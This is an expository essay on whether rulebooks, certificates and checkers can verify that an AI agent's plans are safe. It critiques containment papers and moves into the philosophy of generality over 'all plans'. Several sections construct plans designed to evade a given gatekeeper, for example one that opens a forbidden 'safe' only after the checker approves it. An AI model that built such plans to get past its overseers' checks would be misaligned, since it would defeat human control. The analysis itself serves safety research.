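### Rulebooks and certificates

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an assistant whose plans are small programs that may run for any length of time. A gatekeeper decides from the text of each program whether to run it. The simplest rule forbids one operation, such as opening a safe, and a plan counts as safe if it never performs that operation when run on one fixed input.

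A checkable rulebook is a finite text R that comes with a checking program V, which always stops. V takes the rulebook, a plan p and a certificate c, which is a finite piece of evidence coded as a number. The rulebook covers p if

V(R, p, c) = 1 for some c.

In a rulebook of unsafe plans, for example, the certificate can be a number of steps. V runs the plan for that many steps and returns 1 if the plan opens the safe.

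Checking one certificate always ends, but if a plan has no certificate, someone who tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will search forever. Checkable rulebooks cover exactly the computably enumerable sets of plans. A program can list the plans that pass under a rulebook by trying every plan with every certificate. Conversely, if a program lists a set of plans, the number of steps it takes to list a plan can serve as that plan's certificate.

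A rulebook can cover all the unsafe plans and no others, but no rulebook can do this for the safe plans. For any program e and input x, consider this plan:

run e on x, and if that run ends, open the safe.

The plan is safe exactly when e never stops on x. A sound and complete rulebook for safe plans would therefore let us list all the runs that never end, and no program can produce that list. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction with an operation that harms people.

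Rice's theorem has a similar proof. Suppose some program q has the property in question, but a silent program, which runs forever without doing anything, lacks it. Then the program "run e on x silently, and if that run ends, behave like q" has the property exactly when e stops on x. If the silent program has the property instead, we choose a q that lacks it.

Rice's theorem leaves open whether a rulebook could cover one side of the division. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can cover exactly the side that contains the silent program, because a plan that has done nothing so far may still be about to act. Sometimes no rulebook can cover exactly the other side either. For example, no rulebook covers exactly the plans that eventually answer every input, or exactly the plans that don't. More generally, a rulebook can cover exactly the plans of some kind only if, for every plan of that kind,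 a finite record of what it has visibly done is enough to show that it belongs. "Sounds an alarm on input 0" meets this condition, but "never opens the safe" does not.

### The plan that a sound rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle also shows how to find a missing plan. Let R be a sound rulebook for safe plans, and let n be the length in bits of the rulebook together with its checking program. Define the plan q as follows:

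try the certificates 0, 1, 2 and so on until one shows that R covers q, then open the safe.

Kleene's recursion theorem allows q to use its own text in this way.

1. Suppose R covers q. Then some certificate passes the check. Since each check ends, q eventually reaches this certificate and opens the safe.
2. R would then cover an unsafe plan, but R is sound. So R does not cover q.
3. Therefore no certificate passes, the search never ends, and q never opens the safe.

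The plan q that R leaves out is safe. Anyone who knows that R is sound can conclude this by following this proof, even though R has no certificate for q.

The text of q contains R and its checking program, which take n bits. It also contains instructions for the search, for opening the safe and for referring to its own text. The length of these instructions doesn't depend on R, so q has n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built such plans for four sound checkers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. The fixed part took 938 to 949 characters, so each q was much longer than its checker, and "about n bits" is accurate only for long rulebooks. No checker approved the plan built for it, and none of the plans opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

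### Adding the missing plan

Since q is safe, we can add it to the rulebook R, and the new rulebook, R′, is still sound. Adding q doesn't make q open the safe, because q still searches for a certificate under R, not R′. But R′ leaves out another safe plan, q′, which searches for its own certificate under R′. This plan need not be much longer than q, because R′ can include a short instruction for constructing q from R instead of q's full text.

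The result would be different if a plan could look up whichever rulebook the gatekeeper is using. Such a plan could leave the safe closed as long as the current rulebook did not cover the plan, and open the safe once the plan was added. This would be another version of the rule that reverses announced forecasts. In Pérez-Acle's model a plan cannot do this, because nothing outside the plan changes.

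We can repeat the extension from R to R′ until it stops at some countable stage, as it does with lists of total plans. Each sound rulebook along the way leaves out infinitely many safe plans. If it left out only finitely many, we could add them and get a sound and complete rulebook, which is impossible.

However, every safe plan is in some sound rulebook, because the rulebook that lists only that plan is sound. The difficulty is knowing that it is sound. For example, a plan might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The rulebook that lists only this plan is sound exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so no test of practical length will show the plan opening the safe, but such tests do not prove that it never will.

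### What we lose by refusing it

If we tell plans apart by behaviour, we may lose nothing by refusing q. The plan q never does anything visible, and neither does a program that repeats one idle step forever. A rulebook can easily cover the idle program, so it may already contain a plan that behaves like q.

The same is true of every other safe plan. We can put any program e inside a guard that runs e but waits forever if e is about to open the safe. The guarded program is safe whatever e is. If e was already safe, the guard never intervenes, so the guarded program visibly does the same things as e, though perhaps more slowly. We can recognize guarded programs by their text, so a sound rulebook can cover all of them. Such a rulebook covers every safe behaviour, even though it leaves out infinitely many safe programs.

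The guard works because the rule is a prohibition. If the rule instead requires a plan to answer every input, the plans that satisfy it are the total plans, and a sound rulebook leaves out some behaviours as well as some texts. An agent limited to the rulebook then cannot do some things the rule allows.

### Checking with a time limit

We can avoid undecidability by asking only whether a plan opens the safe within T steps, which we can find out by running it for T steps. We can then ask whether someone could always find out faster by reading the plan's text.

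Suppose a checker D takes a plan and a time limit and always answers correctly. Now consider the plan d_T:

run D on d_T with the limit T; if the answer is "permitted", open the safe, and otherwise stop.

If D answered early enough for d_T to act within the limit, its answer would be wrong, because d_T would open the safe in time after "permitted" and stop without opening it after "forbidden". So D must answer too late for d_T to act within the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that when programs can run other programs efficiently, D needs at least T/c steps for large T, where c depends on D. If running D inside another program takes almost no extra steps, D needs nearly T steps.

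For a given checker, only the step limit T changes in the text of d_T, and writing T takes about log₂ T bits. A limit of a million steps takes 20 bits, and a limit of a trillion takes 40. Each extra bit roughly doubles the limit, and so doubles the number of steps the checker may need.

The correct verdict on d_T is "permitted", because d_T does not open the safe within T steps. But once D gives this verdict, d_T opens the safe, so the verdict gives no protection unless someone stops the plan after T steps.

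Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers at eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, running each checker on the plan written to defeat it. One checker ran the plan for the whole limit and was always right, but took T + 1 steps for a limit of T. The other seven used shortcuts, such as running the plan for half the limit, searching its text for the forbidden operation or flipping a coin, and each was wrong about its own plan at every limit.

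For some plans, a checker that is always right is not much faster than running the plan in an isolated environment and blocking the forbidden operation. A checker that is much faster on every plan must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer. The same applies to computers with finite memory. A program that uses m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so a checker can always decide whether it performs the forbidden operation, but in the worst case this takes a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ.

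### How ordinary programs behave

These proofs use plans written to defeat a particular checker. To see what happens with other plans, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with a few registers, with 200,000 programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. A bounded test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had not opened the safe by then.

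Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within a few steps. The table covers the longest programs and shows the share of unsafe ones that the test wrongly approved.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs approved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

At 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs across all lengths, and at 128 steps or more it missed none. These counts exclude programs whose safety Pérez-Acle could not determine, so the test could still miss an unsafe program that acts very late.

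Longer tests do not remove every kind of error. Another rule in the study is that a program must publish the same sequence whichever of two secrets it receives. Some programs publish the same endless sequence in both cases, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stops, one sequence is longer, so the test wrongly rejects the program. Tests of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the rule, depending on program length, and running the tests for longer did not lower the rate.

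A separate experiment covered all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program opened the safe by step 6. Methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence certified 98.2% of the programs for safety, without error.

These results show that random programs rarely cause the problem. They are weak evidence about programs that an AI agent would submit, because an agent chooses its instructions for a purpose and might have a reason to delay an action or examine the checker. Programs of four instructions are also far too short to contain a checker and a search for certificates. Pérez-Acle accepts that other ways of choosing programs would give other rates, and does not offer the figures as estimates for deployed agents.

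### Separators

A gatekeeper may not need to approve every safe plan. Suppose that there are some plans the gatekeeper must admit, while admitting any other safe plan is optional. A separator is a checkable set that contains every plan the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden plan. If O is the set of plans to admit, P is the set of all permitted plans and A is the separator, then

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A gatekeeper who follows a fixed procedure and always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements if and only if some computable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some plans, A only needs to be computably enumerable.

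For example, suppose the gatekeeper must admit every plan with just two instructions, "load the number k" and "return it". There are infinitely many of these plans, one for each k, but we can recognize them all by reading their text. They never open the safe, and they answer every input. The gatekeeper can admit them all and refuse everything else without breaking either requirement, even though no rulebook covers exactly the safe plans.

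If the gatekeeper must admit every safe plan, then O and P are the same set. A would have to be that set too, so no separator exists. Making some plans optional does not necessarily help. Suppose each plan has an urgent and an ordinary version, and the gatekeeper must admit the urgent version of every safe plan but may reject the ordinary one. Restricting a separator for this case to the urgent versions would give a sound and complete rulebook for safe plans.

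A simple separator can also leave out many safe machines. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a certain kind with three, four or five states, with a separator that admitted only those with no instruction to open the safe. It admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. This loss was avoidable and came from the crude separator rather than from undecidability, since an exact method exists for machines with finitely many states.

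### Checking particular systems

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from their construction that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. They define containment as a procedure that stops a program from acting if it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. Under these assumptions, a containment procedure would have to solve the halting problem.

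*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

This reply is not enough, because the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues needs only one particular program. That program takes any other program and an input for it, runs the program on that input, and then harms people if the run ends. No procedure can decide for every input whether this program will harm people. CSER's better answer is that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions because they think problems such as epidemics and climate change require an unrestricted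 machine. But solving many difficult problems may not require the ability to run every possible program.

Alfonseca and colleagues add that, at best, we must accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true of a procedure that must answer yes or no correctly for every program. But a gatekeeper with a separator can avoid approving any harmful program if it may refuse some harmless ones.

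Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that are certain to stop. If a system always stops and its inputs are L bits long, we can decide whether all its outputs are acceptable by trying all 2ᴸ inputs and checking each output with a "judge" program that recognizes acceptable outputs. For large L, there are too many inputs to check. They suggest a more practical method, which is to run the judge on each output and replace any unacceptable output with an acceptable default. This resembles the guard that prevents a plan from opening the safe. It assumes we can write a correct judge, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

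Their title gives too much credit to halting, because the fixed input length is essential too. Suppose the rule is always to answer 0, and consider a program that responds to the number n as follows:

answer 1 if program e stops on input x within n steps, and otherwise answer 0.

This program stops on every input, but it keeps the rule exactly when e never stops on x. Pérez-Acle uses this example to show that we cannot always decide which programs keep a rule for infinitely many inputs, even among programs that always stop. The replacement method still works here because it can change each 1 to 0 without deciding whether a 1 will ever occur.

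Melo and colleagues also propose starting with a few components proved acceptable and combining them by operations that preserve acceptability. A program can list everything we can build this way. The list is a sound rulebook, so it leaves out some acceptable programs, but it may contain every system its designers need.

### Complexity and proof

A rulebook might miss some safe plans because they are too complex. Hasan (2026) argues for a limit of this kind in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random digits almost certainly have much higher complexity than one digit repeated a million times. In Hasan's argument, x is the record of a single interaction, consisting of an input, the system's output and the rule the output must satisfy.

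Hasan's theorem concerns any sound formal theory whose proofs a program can list. It says that when n is large enough, the theory contains no proof of a statement of the form

x satisfies the rule, and K(x) > n.

To see why, suppose there is such a proof for some large n. We can write a program that searches through the theory's proofs until it finds one of this form, then prints its x. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the theory and the search, plus roughly log n bits to specify n. For large n this total is less than n, so a program shorter than n bits prints x. K(x) is therefore less than n, which contradicts what the theory proved.

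Hasan infers that no verifier of this kind can certify every compliant record whose complexity is above some bound. This does not follow, because the theorem only rules out proofs that a record is both compliant and above the bound, and the complexity may be the only part we cannot prove. Suppose the output is a single digit and the rule is that it must be 0. However complex the input is, we can certify every compliant record by checking that digit.

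The plan that a sound rulebook leaves out is different because the rulebook has no certificate that the plan is safe. The plan's length is not the obstacle, since a rulebook of a few hundred bits can cover "load k and return it" even if k has a billion digits.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on a verifier for all of them. This can make individual outputs easy to check but does not make a system complete. A proof attached to a program is a certificate, so if we accept proofs from one fixed sound theory, the programs with proofs form a sound rulebook. Pérez-Acle notes that this method leaves out infinitely many safe programs.

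### Plans that change and tests that grow

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers a verifier that tests a program on finitely many inputs and approves it if every result is acceptable. This verifier is complete, because it approves every program that keeps the rule. It isn't sound, because a program can behave well on the tested inputs and badly on all the others. However many tests the verifier adds, we can write another program that passes them all and still breaks the rule.

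This mistake is more serious than leaving out a safe plan, but it depends on the verifier seeing only test results. Gumbau Mezquita claims that any verifier that finishes can examine only a limited part of a program's behaviour. However, a verifier that reads the program's text can sometimes establish what the program does on every input. For example, "load 5 and return it" always returns 5, which we can know without running any tests.

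Gumbau Mezquita also considers programs that rewrite themselves. Under certain assumptions, no program can decide for every starting program whether a rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. The paper concludes that we can certify continued safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a system's rule is that it must answer every input, and each new program starts by finding the old program's answer to input 0. If that answer is even, the new program adds 2 to each of the old program's answers. If it is odd, the new program never answers anything. This rewriting method satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and it can turn a program that follows the rule into one that breaks it. But if the first program always answers 0, the second always answers 2, the third always answers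 4, and so on. We can therefore prove that this system will always follow the rule, even though it never stops changing.

The paper links these results to Cantor and Turing with the remark that "no finite or enumerable cover can exhaust an unbounded domain". If "unbounded" means infinite, this is true of finite covers but false of enumerable ones. The list 0, 1, 2 and so on includes every natural number, and a program can list all program texts. The proof about finite tests doesn't need the claim about enumerable covers, because it uses only the fact that some input is still untested at each stage. If the program stayed the same while the tests covered 0, then 0 and 1, and so on, they would eventually reach any input on which it gave an unacceptable answer.

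The remark holds if plans are distinguished by their behaviour and there are infinitely many situations. But if plans are identified with programs, every safe plan appears in the list of program texts, and the difficulty is separating the safe plans from the unsafe ones.

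## Whether a claim about every plan needs a finished totality

If a guard stops a program just before it would open the safe, no program run inside the guard can open it. We can prove this without listing the programs or assuming that they form a set, because the proof works for whatever program we put inside the guard. So we may be able to make true claims about every plan even if nobody could ever collect all the plans.

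### Adding a fourth plan

Suppose an agent has specified three plans, worth 4, 7 and 6 points, and then specifies a fourth worth 9.

| Claim | With three plans | With four plans |
|---|---|---|
| Some plan reaches 7 | True | True |
| No plan exceeds 7 | True | False |
| The second plan is best | True | False |
| Some plan exceeds 8 | False | True |

If the best plan on a list is the second, worth 7, and we add a plan worth more, "some plan reaches 7" stays true because the second plan is still there. "No plan exceeds 7" becomes false and stays false however many more plans we add. The same is true of "the second plan is best", because it means that no plan is worth more than the second. This assumes that a new plan doesn't change what the old ones are worth. In a game, a new strategy for the opponent could lower the payoff that an old strategy guarantees, so even "some plan reaches 7" could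 become false.

Some claims about every plan stay true when new plans are added. If the scoring rule never gives more than 10 points, no plan will score above 10. We know this from the rule, whereas we knew that no plan scored above 7 only because we had checked the three scores.

*Generality explained* (Linnebo 2021) describes this as a difference in what makes a general claim true. If all of Linnebo's students were born on a Monday, that is true because of when each student was born. Every whale is a mammal because being a mammal is part of what it is to be a whale. This explanation, which Linnebo calls generic, doesn't mention any particular whale. Some claims need both kinds of support. To show that every plan on Monday's list and every guarded program leaves the safe closed, we could check each plan on the list and give a general proof for the guarded programs. Only the general proof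 covers programs that nobody has written yet.

A general proof can even show that a plan is the best possible. In matching pennies, Even can secure an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a coin. No plan can secure more, because every plan has an expected payoff of 0 against an opponent who tosses a coin. This proof doesn't compare coin-tossing with other plans one at a time, so it also covers any diagonal strategy that someone thinks of later.

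In other cases there is no best plan. Russell points out in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) that each number in one series may be less than some number in a second series, even if no number in the second is greater than all those in the first. Similarly, every plan may have a better one, even if no plan is better than all the others. "For every plan there is a better one" is false of any finite list, since no plan on the list is better than the top one, but it may still be true of the plans we could go on to specify.

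### "Any" and "all"

In 1908, having concluded that "all propositions" is a meaningless phrase, Russell distinguished "any" from "all" so that he could still state general laws of logic. If we say that any proposition is true or false, we assert an unspecified instance of the law, whereas saying that all propositions are true or false makes a further statement about a totality, which must therefore exist. A geometry proof uses "any" when it begins "Let ABC be a triangle" and never specifies which triangle. Russell had already remarked in 1903 that mathematical formalism presupposes "any".

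Logicians now express this kind of generality with schemas. A schema is a sentence with a blank and a rule for filling it, such as "s never opens the safe", where s can be replaced by the name of any plan. Costantini (2018), in *Open-Ended Generality*, explains that a schema is neither true nor false, although each of its instances is one or the other. Someone who accepts a schema is committed to each of its instances.

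Accepting a schema seems to mean accepting that *all* its instances are true, which would bring back the totality. Shaughan Lavine tries to avoid this with what he calls full schemas, in which the range of names that can fill the blank is open-ended and grows with the language. Someone who accepts "s never opens the safe" as a full schema is also committed to it for plans that nobody can describe yet.

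It is less clear how to deny a schema. If we put "not" in front of "s never opens the safe", the result is a schema on which any plan opens the safe, when we only wanted to say that at least one does. Lavine's solution is to introduce a new name, c, and accept the following schema:

either s never opens the safe, or c opens the safe.

We can then deny the original schema by saying that c opens the safe. Costantini thinks this works but has another objection, that schemas have no truth value and so can't replace general statements. "Everything is identical with itself" seems true, whereas the corresponding schema only gives us a policy for accepting instances.

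"No plan does X" and "the second plan is best" are both easy to turn into schemas. The latter becomes "the second plan is worth at least as much as s". Anyone who accepted this schema when there were three plans would have to withdraw it when the plan worth 9 appeared, but if Costantini is right, they could not say that it had been false.

### What could still be specified

Potentialists can make a claim about every plan without assuming a finished totality of plans. They hold that certain objects come into being one after another in a process that nobody can complete. On this view, "every plan" means "necessarily, every plan that anyone ever specifies", and "some plan" means "possibly, some plan". A claim is possible if it holds at the present stage or some later one, and necessary if it holds at the present stage and all later ones.

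On this reading, "no plan does X" means that nobody could ever specify a plan that does X, and calling a plan the best of all plans means that nobody could ever specify a better one. None of the claims about the four plans then changes its truth value. "No plan exceeds 7" was already false when there were three plans, because someone could specify a plan worth 9. For the same reason, "some plan exceeds 8" was already true.

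Hamkins (2025), in *A Potentialist Conception of Ultrafinitism*, gives a similar example with numbers. Suppose that each stage contains the numbers from 0 up to some largest number. "Every number has a successor" is then false at each stage, because the largest number has none. But the following is true at every stage:

□∀a ◇∃b (b = a + 1)

where □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly". Similarly, "every list leaves out some plan" can mean that, necessarily, given any list of plans, there could be a plan that is not on it. This lets relativists state their view without first assuming a domain that contains every plan.

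### Growth that rules things out

It matters whether specifying one plan can rule out another. Growth is convergent if any two ways of continuing can lead to a common later stage. Program texts grow this way, because if two programmers write different programs, we can always have both. Convergent growth doesn't have to follow a fixed order. Hamkins notes that a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) is easier to think about than most smaller numbers, which we could pick out only by giving about 10¹⁰⁰ digits one by one. A googolplex might therefore become available before many smaller numbers, without preventing them from becoming available later.

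Growth is branching if some choices permanently exclude others. Suppose that someone has left a plan unfinished and must still decide whether it goes left or right in situation 2. Either choice is possible, but once they have chosen left, the plan can no longer go right there. Convergent growth rules this out by the principle

◇□φ → □◇φ

which means that anything that could become permanently true will always remain possible. "The plan goes left in situation 2" could become permanently true, but it does not remain possible if the choice is right.

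Branching also affects which plan is best. Suppose the agent has the plans worth 4, 7 and 6, and the unfinished plan is the only other possible one. It will be worth 9 if it goes left in situation 2, but only 5 if it goes right. The potentialist's version of "no plan exceeds 7" is false at first, because the unfinished plan could still turn out to be worth 9. If the plan then goes right, the claim becomes true. So the truth of a claim about all plans can change even when we read "all plans" as "all plans that anyone ever specifies".

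When growth is convergent and the basic facts about each object never change, we can translate "every" as "necessarily, every" and "some" as "possibly, some" throughout an argument, and the translated argument is valid exactly when the original is valid in ordinary logic. Linnebo reviews this result in *Strict potentialism in modal mirrors*. It lets us leave out "necessarily" and "possibly" and reason as if the collection were finished.

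In *The Modal Logic of Potential Infinity*, Brauer (2020) considers such a result unlikely for branching growth. "Possibly" and "necessarily" cannot express everything a potentialist would want to say about this kind of growth, so Brauer adds an operator for what will eventually happen whichever way the growth goes. The resulting logic is so complex that no program can list its valid formulas, which leads Brauer to doubt that ordinary mathematics has any natural translation into it. In *Divergent Potentialism*, Brauer, Linnebo and Shapiro also find that the standard analysis fails when two possibilities exclude each other. Their example is choice sequences, which are sequences of numbers that someone freely chooses one at a time.

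### Is the finished totality still there?

Hamkins uses potentialism to make sense of ultrafinitism, the view that only comparatively small numbers exist. The logician Harvey Friedman once asked the ultrafinitist Alexander Yessenin-Volpin whether 2¹ was real, then 2², then 2³, and so on. Yessenin-Volpin said yes each time, but took longer and longer to answer. At that rate Friedman would never have reached 2¹⁰⁰. Hamkins thinks that an ultrafinitist could similarly accept more numbers the longer we wait, without ever accepting all of them.

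A theory with a largest number can be extended from within. Suppose the largest number is 100. We can still add and multiply the digits 0 to 9, since the results are all below 100, and this is enough to do school arithmetic with strings of five digits. These strings behave like the numbers from 0 to 99,999, so 100 × 100 now has an answer. Hamkins concludes that it was arbitrary to stop at 100. An agent that could number only 100 plans could likewise use these strings to label 100,000.

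When growth is convergent, however, it has a limit that contains everything that could ever appear. A claim is true of the limit exactly when the potentialist's version of it is true at the stages along the way. Potentialists can therefore describe the whole limit while denying that it exists. Hamkins calls their view "implicitly actualist", where an actualist is someone who accepts the finished totality. He compares them to someone who accepts the real numbers but rejects the complex numbers, even though a pair of real numbers can represent each complex number. Hamkins (2023), in *Varieties of potentialism*, traces a similar objection to Galileo, who argued that if we can always have more, there is already an actual infinity of possibilities.

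The objection is convincing for program texts. "No program text does X" and "nobody could ever write a program text that does X" are either both true or both false, and the same goes for claims about which program is best. Actualists and potentialists still disagree about plurals. An actualist can say that there are some plans such that every plan is one of them, while a potentialist denies this because there is no stage at which all the plans exist. This disagreement doesn't affect whether a particular plan is the best.

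Hamkins thinks that a true potentialist must allow radical branching, and *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (2018) shows that it occurs among the models of a standard theory of arithmetic. The proof uses a program that outputs a finite list of numbers. Whatever the program has output in one model, and whichever number we choose, there is a larger model in which it outputs that number next. What the program does next would then be open. But the larger models are unintended interpretations of arithmetic, which contain extra numbers greater than all the ordinary ones, and the program produces its new outputs only after one of these extra numbers of steps. Anyone who thinks that the ordinary numbers settle what each program does will deny that its behaviour really branches.

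### Truths that are settled in stages

A potentialist can avoid the charge of implicit actualism by adopting what Linnebo calls strict potentialism, the view that truths, as well as objects, come into being in stages. On this view, a claim about every plan is settled at a stage if the plans available by then, together with general facts about any later plans, are enough to make it true. For example, the scoring rule makes it true from the beginning that no plan scores above 10.

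Ordinary logic remains valid if our present methods for generating objects already settle what is true of all of them. Linnebo thinks this is plausible for the natural numbers, because we generate them all by adding 1 and no other method will ever produce a new one. This condition fails for sets of natural numbers in the theory Linnebo develops from Weyl's ideas, because we can use any methods for generating such sets to specify a further method.

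The definition of a total plan refers only to natural numbers and to what we can check by running a program. Given Linnebo's assumption about the natural numbers, his principles therefore imply that we can use ordinary logic to reason about every total plan, even though no program can list these plans and nobody will ever finish generating them. But if there are two actions and infinitely many situations, plans distinguished by behaviour correspond to sets of natural numbers, so Linnebo's theory doesn't allow ordinary logic for claims about all of them.

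Cantor would have objected that we can't study something that varies unless we first fix the range over which it varies, and that this range must be a finished set. Linnebo replies that a method of generation can fix the range without anyone completing it, as with the natural numbers. If nothing fixes the range, a general claim can still be true for a general reason. This seems a good answer to Cantor, but strict potentialists must still say when a truth is settled. Linnebo treats the notion of a settled truth as a "black box", so we can't easily tell whether our present methods for generating plans are the only ones there will ever be.

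### Dummett's argument for a different logic

Dummett held that we should reason about an indefinitely extensible domain using intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. For example, an intuitionist will assert "either some plan scores 10 or no plan does" only if they have a plan that scores 10 or a general reason why no plan could. Ordinary logic lets us assert it without either, as though someone had already looked at every plan.

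"No plan does X" is still equivalent to "every plan fails to do X". But refuting this claim no longer proves that some plan does X. Similarly, we might show that assuming there is no best plan leads to a contradiction and still be unable to conclude that there is one.

Using intuitionistic logic here doesn't require Dummett's view that truth depends on proof or evidence, as Linnebo shows with the example of an open future. If it isn't yet settled which whales will exist in ten years, then the truth of "every whale is a mammal", taken to include future whales, can't be explained whale by whale and needs a general explanation. Linnebo uses a formal model of such explanations to prove that classical logic is valid if we can always explain a general truth by its instances, and that intuitionistic logic is valid whether or not we can.

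Dummett also thought that our grounds for claims about all natural numbers are themselves indefinitely extensible, because Gödel showed how to extend any formal system for proving them. If so, "no plan does X" might have no proof in today's system but have one in a later system. According to Gheorghiu's *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (2026), Wright objected that Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* a system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. We would need a separate argument that the system is consistent before we could add its consistency as a new truth.

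The main difficulty for Dummett is that a growing domain does not by itself justify a change of logic, since convergent growth preserves ordinary logic. He also has to show that a claim about every plan can be true only if something already available makes it true. This is plausible if the future is open and the claim is about what people will decide. It is less plausible for program texts, because whether a given program would ever open the safe doesn't seem to depend on anyone having written it.

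### Generality without a domain

In a doctoral thesis, Costantini accepts that some concepts are indefinitely extensible but still thinks we can speak about absolutely everything. These views seem incompatible because an extension procedure would produce something outside any domain that "every" could range over. Costantini replies that "every" in this ordinary sense is always restricted, but that we can also generalize with a modal operator, which needs no all-inclusive domain. Costantini argues that this kind of generality is as open-ended as a schema but, unlike a schema, gives a statement that is true or false.

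We seem to need Costantini's sense of generality even for simple denials. In this sense, "No plan opens the safe" rules out any plan at all that opens the safe. If the denial covered only the plans in the present domain, a plan outside that domain might still open it. A plan could also be the best of all plans in Costantini's sense, even if no domain contained all its rivals.

The weak point is the modal operator. If "necessarily" means "at every stage", it seems to need a domain of stages, which may itself be extensible. Costantini avoids this by taking the modality as primitive, which means not defining it in other terms. But then it is unclear why a modal claim should cover more than an ordinary claim about every plan. Harding complains that philosophers who use modal operators this way usually don't explain how the generality they express differs from the ordinary kind. We can specify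 the possible program texts by giving the programming language's grammar, but we have no such grammar for the plans an agent could have if we distinguish plans by their content.
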